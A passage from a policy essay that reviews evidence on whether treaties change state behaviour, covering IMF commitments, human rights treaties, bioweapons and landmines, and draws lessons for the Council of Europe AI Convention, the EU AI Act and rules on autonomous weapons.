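The terms μ and ε stand for everything missing from the data. If they are unrelated, they do not bias an ordinary regression. But if governments that join for unmeasured reasons also tend to avoid restrictions for unmeasured reasons, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and an ordinary regression will count what those governments wanted to do anyway as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation among signatories at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. She also estimated that, for an average country that had not signed, the treaty would lower the chance of new payment restrictions by 13 percentage points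 in the first year after the country lifted its old ones, and by almost nothing after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They agree that treaties screen, in that the governments that join are mostly those willing to comply. But they argue that a treaty can also constrain the governments that join, because a government may sign in good faith and want to back out three years later when its reserves run low. They add that a government that brings its policy into line in order to sign has arguably changed it because of the treaty. Trade agreements offer some support for this. Baccini and Urpelainen (2014), in *Before Ratification*, found that developing countries adopted car emission standards between signing a trade agreement with richer countries and ratifying it, so a study that measures change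 only from ratification onward would miss the effect.

The reply is mostly about the statistics. Von Stein's model included a variable that switched on only after a country had signed, so it predicted membership perfectly, which makes estimates of this kind unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model without the correction for selection. The effect in the first year after a restriction was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it. By this comparison, selection explained about four points, and other modelling choices explained most of the drop from Simmons's original 27, chiefly how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

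They preferred matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They began with 66 countries that signed and 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. Most of these periods were useless for comparison, because the estimated chance of signing averaged 43 percent for the signers and 2 percent for the rest. They could match 42 to 47 of the signers with a partner that had the same recent record of restrictions and similar scores on indicators of political will, such as openness to foreign capital.

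| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw figures | 50 points |
| Simmons's original study, with controls | up to 27 points |
| von Stein, correcting for unmeasured causes of joining | 13 points in the first year after a restriction, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing (95 percent interval: 4 to 43) |

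The last two rows measure time from different events, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, competent researchers using the same records found effects ranging from almost none to large. Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger technical argument, but as they concede, matching cannot account for unmeasured causes. An interval from 4 to 43 is also consistent with a trivial effect.

The same problem will be worse for the AI Convention, because the EU plans to implement it through its own laws. Ten years from now, a simple comparison might well show that European ratifiers have better safeguards than countries outside the treaty, even if the treaty produced none of those safeguards.

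### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a closer parallel to AI rules than promises to the IMF are. A government that breaks a promise to the IMF may scare off investors, but one that breaks a human rights treaty seldom faces a comparable penalty. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) uses data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's seats in parliament. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally scored slightly better than those that had not. In an article for general readers, Hathaway wrote that members and non-members of the Convention against Torture were, on average, nearly indistinguishable in their use of torture.

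Hathaway then added controls for war, population, wealth, democracy, foreign aid and other conditions, for fixed differences between countries and for each country's score in the previous year. She concluded that ratification often went with worse conduct than one would otherwise expect. But only two of her ten tests on worldwide treaties gave a statistically significant result, one on genocide and one on torture. Both pointed to worse conduct, but the genocide result was significant only with the controls for individual countries, and the torture result only without them. Her tests therefore give only weak evidence that worldwide treaties made conduct worse, though they also detected no general improvement.

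Most of these tests show the direction of an effect but not its size. One exception is a result on women's political rights. In full democracies, each additional year since ratification was associated with a fall of about 0.04 percentage points in men's share of parliamentary seats. The fall is statistically significant but very small, although it builds up over time because the model starts from the previous year's figure. More generally, Hathaway found signs that ratification was associated with better conduct in full democracies.

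Hathaway explained the poor results elsewhere by what governments gain from ratifying. Joining a treaty declares a position, and if other countries reward the declaration and nobody checks the government's conduct, it can ratify instead of reforming. She also suggested that the results might arise because countries with worse practices are more inclined to ratify, or because outsiders know more about violations in countries that have ratified.

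In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". They argued that governments often ratify treaties for show and sometimes behave worse afterwards, but found that the wider human rights movement improves government behaviour through international civil society. A treaty can contribute to this improvement even if a regression on ratification shows no effect, because campaigners can also quote it to governments that never joined.

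Eric Neumayer, writing in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in the same year, tested whether the effect of ratifying human rights treaties depended on the type of country. Ratification rarely brought improvement in all types of country. Improvement was more likely the more democratic a country was, or the more its citizens took part in international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification had no effect and was sometimes associated with more violations.

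Simmons (2009) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, which combines statistics with case studies. She found that ratification on average improved several measures of civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture. As her theory had predicted, the gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

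Simmons also argues that ratifying has drawbacks for governments. If it had none, they would have rushed to join, yet the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights needed ten years to get the 35 ratifications that brought it into force. She divides governments into sincere ratifiers, who mean to comply; strategic ratifiers, who hope to escape criticism; and governments that support a treaty but fail to join because of obstacles at home. Rulers of countries that had never been democratic tended to ratify late in their time in office, when they were less likely to face the consequences.

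Her categories imply that selection can make a treaty look better or worse than it is. Sincere ratifiers make it look better, as in the IMF case. Strategic ratifiers make it look worse, because they join with bad records and no intention of improving them. Governments that support a treaty without joining it also make it look worse, because they raise the average record of non-members. A researcher who does not know the mix of these governments cannot tell whether an estimate of the treaty's effect is too high or too low.

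Hathaway and Neumayer found the best results in the most democratic countries, whereas Simmons found them in partly democratic ones. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because all three found little hope for harsh dictatorships. Stable democracies may also have little room to improve on the rights these treaties protect. The political science website Good Authority points out that many human rights treaties protect rights that are part of the definition of democracy, such as fair elections, so democracies respect those rights by definition. A post there therefore examines the Minimum Age Convention on child labour, which a democracy can break without becoming less democratic. Rules on government AI are similar in this respect, so the smaller gains that Simmons found in stable democracies may not carry over to AI.

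### When the monitors get stricter

All these studies depend on how they score governments' conduct. For torture and political killing, researchers usually take the scores from the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, which coders convert into numbers. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in the *American Political Science Review* that these scores hide improvement because, over the decades, monitors have gained better access, looked in more places and counted more kinds of treatment as abuse. A police force that behaved the same in 1980 and 2010 would therefore get a worse score in 2010.

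Fariss estimated governments' true respect for rights, which nobody observes directly, from several imperfect indicators. Some were records of events such as mass killings, and researchers revise these records as evidence emerges. Fariss assumed that the standard behind the event records stayed the same over time, but let the standard behind scores based on annual reports change from year to year. If the report-based scores worsen while the event records do not, the model attributes the difference to stricter monitoring.

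The corrected scores show average respect for rights improving since about the 1980s, while the uncorrected scores show little change. The correction also changes the link between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for rights from negative to positive. In 2018 Fariss extended the analysis to more treaties and again found positive relationships. Some of the earlier negative findings may therefore have come from comparing ratifiers in recent, closely watched years with non-ratifiers in years when monitors saw less.

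David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on the data about mass killing, and Fariss defended the result in a reply the following year. The objection is serious because governments could massacre fewer people while their police went on beating suspects. But even if the correction is not exactly right, the uncorrected scores in the earlier studies make treaties look less useful than they are if standards have risen at all.

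A positive relationship after the correction does not prove that treaties caused the improvement either. The number of ratifications almost always goes up, because governments seldom leave human rights treaties. If respect for rights also rises over the same decades, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn about this problem and about serial correlation, which means that a country's score one year closely resembles its score the year before. Thirty years of data on one country therefore provide much less evidence than thirty independent observations, and a study that ignores this can report effects that don't exist.

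Measurements of government AI are likely to have the same flaw. A country that creates an AI register, appoints an auditor and requires agencies to report incidents will uncover more failures than a country that does none of these things, so a count of known failures would make the country that follows the rules look worse.

### Pooling 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, led a team that combined the results of research on many treaties in a meta-analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. He describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact in numbers. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to combine,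 his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the combined analysis covered 53 treaties.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers also recorded which treaties had enforcement mechanisms, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific sanction. *More harm than good* (2022), a Down To Earth news report on the study, gives the numbers.

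| Field | Treaties | With enforcement mechanisms | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

Studies have linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices, more child labour and no gain in health. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, was linked to less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. They may be right, but nearly every country joined the children's convention within about a decade, so researchers had very few non-members for comparison. Simmons used other methods and found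 that children's rights improved.

According to Down To Earth, one study found that countries that signed the Convention against Torture were less likely to torture a year later, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. Averaging the two results gives a number near the middle, which may not describe any country.

The method may also favor treaties that were studied with more data. To compare tariffs with torture and air pollution, the researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error shrinks as a study gets more data, so if two studies find the same effect and one has four times as many independent observations, its Z-statistic will be twice as large. Studies of trade often use thousands of pairs of countries, so unless the analysis fully adjusts for this, some of the advantage of trade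 treaties may reflect larger samples.

#### Enforcement or socialisation

The meta-analysis is the strongest statistical evidence for the enforcement account, though it also contains a finding that seems to contradict that account. Outside trade and finance, the researchers tested four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: transparency, oversight, complaints procedures and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This weakens the managerial account, which relies heavily on transparency, and is a bad sign for the AI Convention, which has reporting and a duty to provide for complaints but no sanctions. Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

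That advice goes well beyond the evidence. Outside trade and finance, the analysis covered 33 treaties, and by Down To Earth's count only two of them, both environmental, had enforcement mechanisms. The study therefore cannot show what sanctions would do for a human rights treaty. The two environmental treaties may also have done better for reasons other than sanctions, such as cheaper technology. In trade and finance, where nine treaties had enforcement and eleven did not, enforcement made no difference, Poirier told Nautilus.

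Before they had results, the researchers planned to examine enforcement. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists it among the comparisons to make, but uses a wider meaning that includes naming and shaming as well as fines and legal penalties. The published comparison of four treaty features does not settle whether criticism from other states helps even if oversight written into the treaty does not.

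According to Hoffman, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. This seems to contradict the enforcement account, because if treaties worked through sanctions, the effect should appear once the treaty is binding. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work mainly through socialisation during the negotiations, when officials meet their counterparts, campaigners get involved and newspapers pay attention.

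Selection may also explain the large effect at signature. In Von Stein's study, IMF members complied best in the year they signed, largely because the Fund generally did not let them sign unless they already complied, and restrictions rose somewhat about two years later. If governments sign when they are already changing policy, a study that starts at signature will measure them when their compliance is highest. The later decline in the effect would then mean that their enthusiasm had faded or that non-members had caught up. A third possibility is that governments change policy early to gain a treaty's benefits, as developing countries did with car emissions. All three explanations predict a large effect at signature, and the pooled data cannot separate them.

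The timing result is a bad sign for the AI Convention whichever explanation is right. Governments finished negotiating it in 2024, so if it had its main influence during the negotiations, most of that influence has already happened. Poirier also reports that treaties negotiated by small groups, perhaps fewer than five countries, seem to do better than those with hundreds of members. More than five countries negotiated the AI Convention.

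### Judgments against someone else

Down To Earth lists the European Convention on Human Rights among treaties with negative estimated effects, which is odd because it probably has the most powerful court of any human rights treaty. One reason may be that recording whether a country has ratified is a poor way to measure a court's effects. France ratified in 1974, but the judgments that changed French law came years or decades later.

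In a 2014 article in *International Organization*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer and the political scientist Erik Voeten examined whether European Court of Human Rights rulings on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people changed the law in countries that had not been in court. A ruling by the court binds only the state that lost the case. Attitudes across Europe were changing anyway, so counting the reforms after each ruling would have overstated the court's effect. Helfer and Voeten therefore also tracked policies in the same field that the court's rulings had not affected, and used these to estimate how fast the law would have changed without a judgment.

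The study found that a European judgment against one country substantially raised the chance of reform across Europe. The effect was especially large where the public was least accepting of sexual minorities, provided that national courts could use European rulings to strike down laws or that the government was not ideologically opposed. This is unusually good evidence that law can change the conduct of governments it does not strictly bind. Comparing countries within one policy field deals with selection better than comparing treaty members with non-members, since every country in the study belonged to the same treaty.

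However, the court still had some power over these other countries. A government that kept a law like the one its neighbour had just lost a case over could expect a citizen to bring the same case against it. Governments may have changed their laws partly because they were persuaded and partly to avoid losing in court. The study also covers only laws, which parliaments can change quickly and anyone can look up. It is weaker evidence of how police officers or welfare officials behaved afterwards.

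### Rights with an organisation behind them

The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg applied similar methods to constitutions in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). Like treaties, constitutions have no enforcer above the state. Chilton and Versteeg compared the rights in countries' constitutions with how governments behaved, and also used survey experiments and country case studies.

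Their main finding is that rights people exercise through organisations, such as freedom of religion and the right to form a trade union or political party, were associated with better protection in practice, while individual rights, such as free speech and freedom from torture, generally were not. They explain the difference by who has the means to resist. A union or church has members, money, lawyers and a reason to defend the right it depends on, whereas a person beaten by the police has no such resources unless someone else provides them.

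Selection could also explain part of this. A country with strong unions may write union rights into its constitution because the unions demanded it, and those unions might have protected themselves without the text. This is largely compatible with Chilton and Versteeg's account, in which organisations provide most of the protection and the constitution gives them a tool.

Most protections against government AI are individual rights, such as a rejected applicant's right to contest a decision, an asylum seeker's right to ask for an explanation, or a passer-by's right to object to a face scan. On Chilton and Versteeg's evidence, governments find these rights easiest to neglect. AI rules should hold better where an existing organisation represents the people affected, as when a public sector union objects to software that ranks its members. A rule that let campaign groups complain on behalf of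 welfare applicants would have some of the same advantage.

### From torture and tariffs to AI

Trade treaties work well even without formal sanctions, but trading partners can retaliate against each other, so their success is a poor guide to rules on government AI. Treaties against torture are the better comparison, because the victims are individuals and other states have little reason to intervene. AI rules should be easier to apply than bans on torture, though, because torturers work in secret, whereas a ministry that buys software usually has a contract, a budget line and a supplier. Many duties in AI rules also require only a document, so anyone with access can check whether the agency has written it, and officials can comply without giving up anything the government wants. Bans on particular uses of AI are more like bans on torture, since a police force that believes face recognition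 catches criminals has a motive to keep using it.

Hathaway counted the years since a country ratified a treaty because she expected any effect to be slow. The studies that found improvements followed countries over decades, but a government may replace an AI system several times before researchers have enough data to judge the rule that covers it.

The EU AI Act will be hard to study in the usual way because it applies to all 27 member states, which leaves no EU countries outside it for comparison. Article 99(8) lets member states choose whether to allow heavy fines on public bodies, so researchers could compare those that do with those that do not. But a government that allows its own ministries to be fined is probably more law-abiding to begin with, which brings back the selection effect. Helfer and Voeten's design looks more promising. Researchers could compare a use of AI that the Act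 bans with one that it permits, within the same police force. They would still have to check whether officers had moved their work from the banned use to the permitted one, because that would make the ban look more effective than it was.

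## What states did under weapons treaties without enforcement

Statistical studies average over many governments, so they reveal little about why any one of them complied with a treaty or broke it. A historian writing a case study of a single government or treaty can read internal documents, interview the people involved and put their decisions in order. This helps to show what officials wanted and whether their conduct changed before or after the rule. But a case study can't show how typical the case is. Historians also prefer dramatic cases, so treaties that every government kept without incident get less attention.

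Treaties on biological weapons and landmines are useful comparisons for military AI because both required armies to give up a weapon and neither set a penalty for keeping it.

### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Members may still keep disease agents for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research, so an illegal laboratory can look much like a legal one. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

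The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. It required much more of the Soviet Union, whose programme dated from the 1920s. The Soviet government had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, it interpreted the Protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first and kept developing them, since the Protocol banned only their use. The 1972 convention banned development too.

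The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and at the same time began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that ran much of the work. *Biological Weapons*, also from FAS, says Biopreparat had some forty facilities and puts the whole programme at 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. All these accounts describe an enormous breach, though their counts differ because outsiders had to piece the programme together afterwards.

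The Biological Weapons Convention's own procedures did not expose the Soviet weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly doubted this but had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. In *Biohazard*, Alibek recalled more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan.

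Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private rather than take the matter to the Security Council. In 1992 they agreed with Russia on visits to one another's sites. Russian officials opened civilian institutes but never the military laboratories, and the visits stopped. In *The Soviet biological weapons program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) conclude that Gorbachev tried to end the programme but that the two governments never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. Members of the treaty later spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the treaty still has no such system.

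This fits the enforcement account well. The Soviet government was breaking a demanding rule, it was unlikely to be caught, and its main rival had disarmed. The managerial account explains much less, because the ban was clear and a state needs no special capacity to refrain from building weapons plants.

It is harder to establish why the leadership continued the programme. Most of the people who talked had worked in the civilian part, and even the managers there did not have the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were secretly continuing too. If the leadership believed the same, it was acting partly out of fear, and inspections that reassured both sides might have helped more than a threat of punishment. If it wanted an advantage, inspections would have helped mainly by exposing the programme.

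The treaty had one visible effect on Soviet conduct: the government hid its weapons work behind civilian institutions. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a congressional testimony, reports that from 1949 the government had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. The accusation was useful only because people found such weapons repellent, so exposure of the Soviet programme would have been embarrassing. The prospect of embarrassment led the government to conceal the programme but not to end it.

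### Landmines

In the mid-1990s governments tried to use the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to restrict anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block a ban. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a Global Rift newsletter article, describes how supporters of a ban bypassed them. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Small and middle powers worked on the treaty with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of civil society groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997. That December, 122 countries signed.

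Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must immediately stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban landmines. The treaty has no penalties, but by Landmine Monitor's count 94 members have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. At the time of the report, Greece and Ukraine were in breach because they still held stocks, 17 and 15 years after their deadlines.

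Mine clearance has gone more slowly. Of the 32 members that still had a clearance deadline to meet, 26 had been working towards it for 20 years or more. The managerial account predicts this difference, since an army can blow up a warehouse of mines in months, while finding mines in fields takes decades and a lot of money.

Some of the 55 million mines were probably old, and some governments would have scrapped theirs anyway. Finland and Poland are better evidence that the treaty was effective, because both border Russia and no one would have punished either for staying out. Finland joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines that its army had kept for a possible war. Poland signed in 1997 and had destroyed most of its roughly one million mines by the time it ratified in December 2012.

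#### States that never joined

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. Yet before 2024 it did not transfer the banned mines to anyone, produced no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Supporters of the treaty credit this restraint to the stigma it attached to mines. But American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents, against whom minefields are of little use, so it is hard to tell whether the restraint came from stigma or lack of need.

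American policy on paper was less steady. President Obama renounced the mines outside Korea in 2014, and the first Trump administration allowed them again in 2020, as the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts. President Biden restored the limits in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy. His memorandum describes mines as a "force multiplier" and lets regional commanders authorise their use anywhere in the world (Department of War, 2025).

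The same memorandum keeps a ban on "persistent" mines, meaning those that do not destroy and deactivate themselves. Every activated mine must self-destruct within 30 days, which is stricter in some respects than international law requires. The memorandum cites a 1996 protocol to the CCW, which campaigners had found so inadequate that they pursued the Ottawa treaty instead. The United States accepted this weaker protocol, and its rule still appears in American military orders. This doesn't prove that the protocol restrains the Pentagon, because an army that expects to advance has its own reasons to avoid leaving live mines in its path. Russia also accepted the protocol, but has laid mines extensively in Ukraine.

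Other non-members have shown little restraint. Landmine Monitor found extensive use by Russia and Myanmar in 2024 and 2025, and reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. AP's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that in Myanmar the army and the militias fighting it both lay mines, and that the country recorded 1,891 casualties in 2025, the most anywhere for the third year running. Any stigma the treaty created has done little to restrain governments that are fighting for survival and already have few allies.

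#### The withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence and foreign policy establishments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland backed leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five states gave formal notice between June and August, citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025 and Finland and Poland in early 2026. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to the demining charity Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). A few other states have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

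The remaining members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting. Abramson reports that New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American countries, complained that the text was too weak. Nobody proposed a sanction, and none would have been lawful, since the treaty allows members to leave. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland now plan to manufacture millions of mines.

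Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not permit suspension. Landmine Monitor found increasing signs that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, but the scale was unclear.

Finland gave up a million useful mines without any threat of punishment and kept to the ban for more than a decade, contrary to what a simple version of the enforcement account would have predicted. Going without mines was a smaller sacrifice in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed remote, than after 2022. The rule's depth, meaning how much it required Finland to sacrifice, therefore became much greater although its text stayed the same. The Russian threat alone does not explain Finland's withdrawal, however, because Norway also borders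 Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

The five states also left openly, through the procedure in the treaty, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in and cheated. This is probably partly because a democracy could hardly build millions of mines without its parliament and press finding out. But leaving openly also suggests that they took the law seriously enough not to break it, even when they no longer wanted to be bound. They complied until they left, but after that the treaty no longer affected them. Any state that joins the Council of Europe's AI Convention will be able to leave in a similar way.

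### The rules on military AI

The AI Convention and the EU AI Act leave out defence, and few of the rules that do cover military AI are binding. General humanitarian law still applies, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Beyond that, governments have mostly written their own policies or signed statements of principle.

The most detailed policy on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012, made minor changes in 2017 and rewrote it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way. It requires senior officials to review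 such a weapon before development and before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base. The 2023 version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the reviewers, but it also exempted supervised systems that defend drones.

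The department wrote the directive, carries out the reviews and can change the text. Congress provides some outside pressure by requiring the department to report changes to the directive and, through 2029, to report annually on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Unlike foreign governments, Congress can also cut funding if it objects to what the department reports.

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. States that endorse it say they will review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test them and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early version committed states to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration,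 but Russia and China had not.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose documents also have no legal force.

| Summit | Endorsements | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Both endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Only the United States endorsed |
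| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | Neither endorsed |

The documents also became more concrete, from a general call to action in The Hague to a list of principles in Spain. Enforcement theorists would expect support to shrink as commitments become more specific. But the wording may not have mattered much, because a new American administration that was generally sceptical of such statements took office between the last two summits. Either way, a government loses almost nothing by dropping out of a voluntary declaration.

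#### The Geneva decision

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva. On 21 November they agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", in the words of the conference president, quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some states had objected to the word "negotiate". Most wanted a binding treaty, but the decision required consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

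The president expects the talks to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use under regulation. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Under the consensus rule, the governments that would give up the most can limit how much any state gives up, as happened with mines before the Ottawa Treaty.

#### What the armies are doing meanwhile

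On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also create its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress has to authorise a command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if no legislation arrives.

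On that schedule the command would operate for about a year before the Geneva talks are due to finish. This breaks no rule. Many of its drones may have human pilots for the whole flight, and those would not count as autonomous weapons. But piloted drones are becoming more autonomous. In Ukraine both sides use drones that can follow a target on their own after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot still chooses the target, but little more than a software change might be needed for a drone to choose its own.

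### How military AI compares with germs and mines

How easily others can see a breach matters a great deal, and in this respect military AI looks more like biological weapons than like mines. A mine stays in the ground, and deminers can often identify its type. But if a treaty required a soldier to approve every target, a drone strike on a truck would leave the same wreckage whether a soldier or a program had picked the truck. The proof would be in the drone's records, which belong to the army under suspicion. A treaty could require armies to keep these records and hand them over after a disputed strike, but armies would be reluctant because the records would also show an enemy how the weapon works.

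The military value of AI is high and probably rising. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones, and Finland could give up mines while it felt safe. Autonomy can help armies fight through jamming and make up for a shortage of soldiers, and the states that want it most are at war or preparing for one. They are also building institutions around it. The Pentagon memo orders the services to set up career fields for robotics, so there will soon be officers whose promotion depends on these weapons. Chayes and Chayes argued that bureaucratic routine helps treaties survive, but it can also make a weapon harder to ban if the routine forms before the treaty does.

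Stigma is the weakest of the three. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for two decades, while Hegseth presented the new command in a speech and named the project behind it after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. Opinion could still change, as it did on mines, which armies had used for more than a century before the ban. But the campaign against mines succeeded partly because people could see the victims and what had injured them. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon may never learn that software chose the target.

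If the Geneva talks fail, the states that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as Canada did with the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty and would probably not join the new one either, so it would mostly bind countries that do not make these weapons. It might still make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public, but it would offer little protection in the kind of war that led Finland to order mines again.

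## Survey experiments on how the public reacts when a government breaks international law

Explanations that rely on domestic pressure assume that people at home care when their government breaks a rule. In Simmons's account, for example, campaigners would gain little from a treaty if the public did not care about a breach. Political scientists test this assumption with survey experiments.

Suppose 1,000 people read that a housing office uses software to rank applicants, and 54 percent approve. Another 1,000 read the same text plus a sentence saying that the software breaks a treaty, and 46 percent approve. Because researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the extra sentence probably caused the 8-point gap. Researchers can't assign treaties to countries at random, but they can assign the sentence that way, which avoids the selection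 effect. However, this design measures only what people say about a policy, which may have little influence on what the government does.

### Torture, prisons and refugees

*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) surveyed about 2,800 American adults. They read that American forces often capture enemy fighters who may know about future attacks, and that some officials think interrogation methods including torture would help get the information. Half also read that these methods would violate international law and treaties the United States had joined. That half was about 6 percent less supportive of torture.

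Bassan-Nygate and colleagues ran a simplified version in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 3,000 people in each, and measured support for torture on a scale from 1 to 5 (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments*).

| Country | Average support for torture | Change among people who read that it was illegal |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3.6 | −0.09 |
| Nigeria | 3.3 | −0.44 |
| Israel | 3.2 | −0.14 |
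| United States | 2.7 | −0.23 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | −0.25 |
| Germany | 2.0 | −0.08 |
| Japan | 2.0 | −0.11 |

The average drop was 0.19, almost the same as in Wallace's original data. This is equivalent to 19 people in every 100 moving one step down the scale while everyone else stayed put. In India and Germany the change was small enough that it might be due to chance. Germans already opposed torture, so the law had less room to change their views, but Brazilians opposed it almost as strongly and their views changed three times as much. Across the seven countries, people who felt more strongly that governments should obey international law reacted more.

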